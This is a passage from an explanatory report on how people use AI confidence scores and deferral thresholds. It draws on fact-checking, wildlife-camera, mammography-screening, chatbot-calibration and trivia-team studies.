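People who lose accuracy by departing from high-confidence AI advice may underrate the AI or overrate their own evidence. To distinguish these errors, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good people's own evidence was from the judgments they made without the AI's probability. They then calculated what an ideal reader would conclude by combining that evidence with the AI's probability.

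An ideal reader would have been right about 2.2 percentage points more often than the participants. Correcting only the participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have gained 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the AI would have gained 0.1. The participants were too sure of themselves, as 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

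This differs from the radiology experiment, where the best-fitting formula gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves. This explanation is a guess, and the fact-checking analysis assumes that all participants combined the two kinds of evidence the same way.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. This only slightly reduced the accuracy of their own evidence, except on statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance, where that evidence pointed to the right answer about 2.7 percentage points less often.

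When people must make every decision, a developer might exaggerate the AI's probabilities to offset their stubbornness. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would produce 74.7% accuracy if people kept interpreting the numbers as before. Once people learned that the numbers were exaggerated, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they reach with unexaggerated ones.

The researchers also used the curve to estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting new participants. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but doing so would raise accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the AI's own, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. If people decided every statement after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to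 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model exactly as they did to the same probability from the old one.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

The fact-checkers who received uncertain statements saw a probability, but no message that the AI had passed the case on. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such a message in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the pictures these cameras take are empty, and conservation workers need to find the ones with animals.

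The researchers searched for the range of AI scores where deferring to a person would most improve overall accuracy, and chose one that covers about 1% of images. They estimated that having people check only those images would cut the time spent on a month's images from about 302 hours to about three.

They then showed 198 online participants 80 images that the AI had deferred on: 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess and 20 with both. The guess was a statement such as "no animal present", without a score. The table shows how often participants were right. The two figures in the last column are calculated from the averages the paper reports.

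| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No deferral notice** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Deferral notice** | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, but less accurate when shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues believe that the notice made people concentrate harder because they inferred that the image was difficult. The study did not record how long people spent on each image, so this explanation is untested.

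Their data support a better explanation of the harm from the guess. Without any message, participants disagreed with the AI on 30% of the images it got right and 55% of those it got wrong. Seeing the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. In both cases, participants followed the AI on about one in six of the images where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. The loss was larger than the gain because they had more right answers to give up when the AI was wrong than wrong answers to fix when it was right.

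The size of the harm depends on how the researchers chose the images. They selected images so that the AI was right on half of them, but it was right on 58% of all the images it deferred on. At 58%, the same gains and losses would reduce accuracy by less than one point instead of nearly two. The guess would help if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images.

### Whether the two experiments disagree

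In one experiment, showing the AI's prediction on uncertain cases helped slightly, if at all, and in the other it did harm. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants saw different things. A fact-checker who sees "52%" can tell that the AI is nearly guessing. In the other experiment, participants saw predictions such as "No animal present", which convey no doubt, and they had just practised on ten images of which the AI got nine right. A deferral notice should have corrected the impression that the AI was reliable, but accuracy was still about three points lower when the AI's guess appeared beside the notice.

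The fact-checkers could also look things up, and the AI was right on about 60% of the statements it was unsure about. The people looking at animal pictures had only the image, and they did no better than chance on the images the AI got wrong.

Both results suggest that people can decide uncertain cases about as well, or better, without seeing the AI's answer, and that if they do see it, they should also see how unsure the AI is. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their pattern will hold for other data or for more expert users.

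### A risk score in Swedish breast screening

A Swedish trial used thresholds to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Swedish screening normally requires two. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or a procedure with AI. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had described the procedure in detail in an interim report on the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

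The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which is a ranking rather than a confidence score. The developers set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would fall at each level, so a 10 means that a scan is among the most suspicious, not that cancer is certain. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans with a 10 went to two. The AI never cleared a woman or called her back on its own.

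The radiologists saw the risk score of every scan in their worklist and on the screen with the images. They first read each scan without further help, then, for scores of 8 to 10, saw marks the AI had placed on suspicious areas, each with its own score. The second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, as is standard in that region. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They nevertheless called back only 189 of the 490 women, and 136 of those called back had cancer.

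The interim report shows how sharply the score separated the scans:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, and 1.5% of women in each group were called back unnecessarily.

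The main test was how many cancers were found between screenings, since radiologists missed some of them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial needed only to show that the AI procedure was not much worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

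The trial is strong evidence for the whole procedure but cannot show which part helped, because radiologists in the AI group had risk scores, marks on suspicious areas and a different allocation of second readings. A trial that hid the score and used it only to assign second readers would show whether seeing it matters. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, with a partly similar design. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results, and any scan the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

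### What can go wrong with a threshold

A visible score can anchor the person reading the case, pulling their judgment toward it before they have weighed the evidence. Lång and colleagues used this effect on purpose. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. They found no sign of harm, but they warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much if they believe it is safe. The danger is greatest for low scores, because no second radiologist looks at those scans.

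Thresholds also change the practice people get. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800 if the 44% cut fell evenly on everyone. If the AI decided every case it was confident about, people would see only the uncertain ones and could lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. There is little evidence on how much skill people would lose. The fact-checking sessions lasted only about 45 minutes, and 14 of the 16 radiologists in the Swedish trial already had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

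Automation also leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. In the bank's example, a threshold of 70% gives more right answers than any other simple rule, but 100 of the 800 automated decisions are wrong. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that 26 of 1,254 breast cancers, about 2%, had the lowest possible risk score. Radiologists had found only three of these at screening and the other 23 were found later, so a human reader would not have caught most of them either. In the Swedish trial, letting the AI clear cases scored 1 to 7 by itself would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings but missed the six cancers that radiologists found among those cases.

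A threshold can also become wrong after the developer sets it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the software from the Swedish trial. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer version to 93.5%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that when British clinics installed Google's mammography AI, their data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed resetting.

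Developers can look for such problems by also sending a random sample of automated cases to people. In a sample of 200, a person would find about 10 mistakes if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and about 20 if its error rate has doubled, a difference that is usually large enough to notice. This check would not work for low-risk mammograms. Radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 of those scans, so a sample of 200 would almost always contain none, even if the AI had begun to miss several times as many.

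## Percentages beside language model answers

Developers can get a confidence score for a language model's answer in three main ways, whether they display the score or compare it with a threshold. These methods may give different scores for the same answer.

### Where the percentage comes from

A language model builds a reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes how researchers take the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D in a multiple-choice question and rescale them to add up to 100%. The result is much like a classifier's score.

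An open question has no fixed list of answer options, so researchers can calculate a confidence score by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. They can also use a method called "p(true)", in which they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the word "true" as the score.

The second way is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the replies agree. The third is to ask the model to state a percentage.

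Suppose someone asks a model who painted *The Laughing Cavalier*, and it correctly answers "Frans Hals". The invented numbers below show how the scores could differ.

| Method | What the developer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.50 for "Frans", then 0.90 for "Hals" | 45% |
| Repeated answers | 12 of 20 replies name Hals, 9 as "Frans Hals" and 3 as "Hals" | 60% |
| p(true) | 0.75 for "true" and 0.25 for "false" | 75% |
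| Stated percentage | The model writes "90%" | 90% |

The first score is lower than the second because some of the probability went to "Hals" alone, and only the second score counts both wordings as the same answer. The third score comes from a different question, since a model may recognise a name that it would not reliably produce. The fourth has no fixed relation to the other three.

Agreement among replies can also mislead. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all 20 replies and get a score of 100%.

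Steyvers and Peters report that scores from token probabilities have tended to track accuracy from question to question better than the percentages a model states. Training can improve the stated percentages. After researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence on trivia questions, its percentages had an AUC of 0.83. Independent tests usually rely on stated percentages because companies often don't give outsiders access to the token probabilities of their leading models.

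### How well calibrated the models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a study posted in July 2026. Each model answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and gave a percentage with each answer. The questions covered arithmetic, physical reasoning and the exact wording of books. A fourth set asked for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

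The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25% gives 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
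| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Honest guessing | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by writing "50%" after every answer. Nearly all its percentages were either about 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

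The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects accuracy and calibration as well as how well the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on a share *a* of questions and always states *a* is perfectly calibrated on average and scores *a*(1 − *a*). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so a constant 82.7% would have scored 0.143. The model scored 0.103, so its percentages helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right on 70.5% and scored 0.105, where a constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's percentages therefore improved on a constant much more than the model's did.

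Calibration also depends on the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in proofs. At the highest level of confidence, which matters most for automating decisions, the errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A "nearly certain" answer was therefore much safer to act on from GPT-5.2 than from Gemini 3.1.

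Question difficulty also has a large effect on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science trivia and reading questions.

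For one of the six sets, the researchers could use American life tables to calculate the true probability of being right. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and gave the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For guesses within one year, the stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%.

Across all the life-table questions, five models trained to reason at length before answering stated an average confidence of 53.5%, and their answers had a 54.2% chance of being right. Six ordinary chat models stated an average of 66.5%, but their answers had a 52.8% chance of being right. The chat models also gave round numbers in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

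A chatbot's "90%" could be too high on a hard legal question and too low on an easy science one. A developer can correct a classifier's scores once for its single task, but people ask chatbots about many subjects, and a correction that suits one kind of question may make the scores less accurate on another.

Answers to open questions are also harder to check. A classifier's answer can be compared directly with the label, but with an open question, someone has to decide whether "Hals" counts as "Frans Hals" before calibration error can be calculated. Longer answers leave more room for disagreement about what is correct.

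### What people infer from the text alone

People form an impression of how likely an answer is to be right even when no percentage appears beside it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; journal publication January 2025) compared those impressions with the model's own confidence and its actual accuracy in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the researchers measured their confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, and the researchers measured its confidence with the p(true) method, which uses the probability the model assigns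 to its own answer being true.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers told the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and different participants read those explanations. The table compares the results. The last row for each measure covers only the cases in the second experiment where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence.

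| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error:** model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People's estimates, ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People's estimates, fitting wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC:** model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People's estimates, ordinary wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People's estimates, fitting wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

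With ordinary wording, people overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. They also did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities, which were not shown to them, separated the two fairly well.

Some of the overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the questions participants saw, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Participants who based their expectations on everyday use of a similar model would have guessed too high. The choice of questions cannot explain the low AUC, which depends on the order of the estimates, not their average.

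Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at judging whether it was correct. The median long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The shortest replies, which gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", had about nine. Across the three models, participants' estimates had an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies, which is not a meaningful difference. Unlike a classifier's score, a chatbot's percentage appears beside text that may itself sound certain, and people tend to take confident human advisors for knowledgeable ones.

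Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the text sounds more confident than the model's internal probabilities justify. First, developers train models on people's preferences between replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Second, once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

Wording also had a strong effect. For all three models, "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates and "I am sure" raised them. To see what would happen if the words matched the model's confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the second experiment using only the cases in which the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" at or below 65% confidence, "sure" above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between.

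People's estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o mini, their estimates even had a lower calibration error than the model's own confidence, which was somewhat too low. The improvement is probably a little exaggerated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary wording.

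Fitting the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell which answers to doubt, but it did not change the accuracy of their decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82% of the time. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, they answered 51% of questions correctly and the model answered 52% correctly. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of those questions.

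As in the income experiment, people who doubted an answer usually had no better one to give. Outside an experiment, they might have looked one up.

### A number beside a chatbot's answer

Chatbots commonly carry a general warning, such as the one Michael and colleagues quote from ChatGPT, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Because the warning is the same for every answer, it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check, and a constant confidence score has the same problem.

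Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested percentages for individual answers. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with a reply that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Participants could check a reply by clicking on its links or searching the web before choosing their own answer.

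A classifier's percentage usually applies to one label, but a long language model reply makes many claims, and it is unclear what a single percentage for all of them means. If a reply contains five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A reader who sees "90%" cannot tell whether it is the chance that the average claim is right or the chance that the whole reply is free of errors.

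Participants saw one of four displays. The baseline group saw only the reply. A second group also saw a percentage that the model had stated for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram of the argument, with a percentage stated by the model for the main claim and for each point for or against it. The fourth saw red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability, and could point at a word to see its percentage. All the percentages expressed uncertainty, so 30% meant the model was fairly confident.

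| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage for the reply | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A percentage for each point | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The single percentage made people less sure of their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the AI overall. People who saw it accepted 77% of the right replies and 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% in the baseline group. These differences could be due to chance, but both are in the unhelpful direction.

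Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard and that language models are often overconfident even when wrong. Their choice of questions may also have made the scores less useful. They balanced the eight replies by both correctness and the model's uncertainty. If right and wrong replies therefore had similar percentages, the scores barely distinguished between them and could not have helped anyone choose better.

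Shading words by their probability was the only display that made people agree with the AI more often. Most words in a reply are easy to predict and so go unshaded, which may reassure readers. A word's probability also measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. A model can give "illness" a low probability because "disease" would fit equally well, and give high probabilities to the words of a false sentence.

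The percentages for each point reduced how much people checked. By the study's estimates, participants who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Other figures in the paper do not quite match these, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. These participants may have taken the diagram as a sign that the reply had already been checked, although the percentages came from the same model that wrote the reply.

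The single percentage did not significantly reduce checking, and it may have added little to the selective checking a score should encourage. People who saw it reported searching the web for 38% of the right replies and 53% of the wrong ones. The baseline group also reported searching more for wrong replies (57%) than for right ones (48%), though that difference was not significant.

Verbal hedges can work differently from numeric confidence scores. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with advice from a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, however accurate the advice was. A hedge that helps regardless of accuracy may simply make people consider the advice without accepting it outright, whereas a confidence score helps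 by indicating which advice to follow.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Access to AI answers, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong, nearly stopped participants from declining hard questions. In one experiment, the rate of declining fell from 44% to 3%.

### Trivia teams and their AI teammates

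In all these experiments, people judged answers from one AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experienced trivia players who worked with two AIs at a time and could also let an AI answer on its own. The 23 players formed nine teams for two tournaments. The teams chose two AIs for each game from 16 systems, which they knew only by nicknames. Entrants in an open competition had built the systems from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

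The game had two kinds of question, and the players saw different signals in each. In the first kind, a moderator read out clues and the first player or AI to buzz could answer. A wrong early answer lost the team five points and its chance at the question. Between rounds, a team could mute an AI on questions of this kind for the rest of the game. The players had to decide based on the AI's record so far, without seeing its answer to the next question or any confidence score for it.

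Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Together, the teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight, although 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment. A mute button is a crude threshold because it silences an AI on questions it would get right as well as those it would get wrong. With a calibrated score for each question, teams could in principle mute only the doubtful answers.

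In the second kind of question, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw both its AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and one of their two AIs, picked at random, would have been right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by choosing a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

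One of the researchers watched recordings of the discussions and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. The teams hardly mentioned the scores.

| Reason | Share of decisions | Right when teams relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| The two AIs agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | not reported |
| A confidence score | 2.2% | 52.3% |

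The 52.3% is a rough figure. Even if the shares covered all 1,440 decisions in this part of the game, 2.2% would be only about 32 cases, so chance alone could move the result by 17 points either way. Players may also have looked at a score without mentioning it. Every team saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether the teams would have done worse without them.

Agreement between two AIs works on the same principle as agreement among repeated answers from one model, and the players seem to have discovered this themselves. It can also mislead in the same way. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. When one AI repeated a team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

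Another problem was that the scores came from different systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. The AI called RodeRunner answered carbon with a score of 93%, and Magicarp correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen and kept that answer, but a team that followed the higher score would have been wrong.

Suppose one system is right on 60% of the answers it scores at about 93%, and another is right on 80% of those it scores at about 87%. Each score is useful to someone who knows that system's record, but a reader who compares the two numbers directly will favour the answer that is less likely to be right. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the scores of different systems on a common scale before people see them side by side. In this example, recalibrating each system would change the displayed scores to 60% and 80%.
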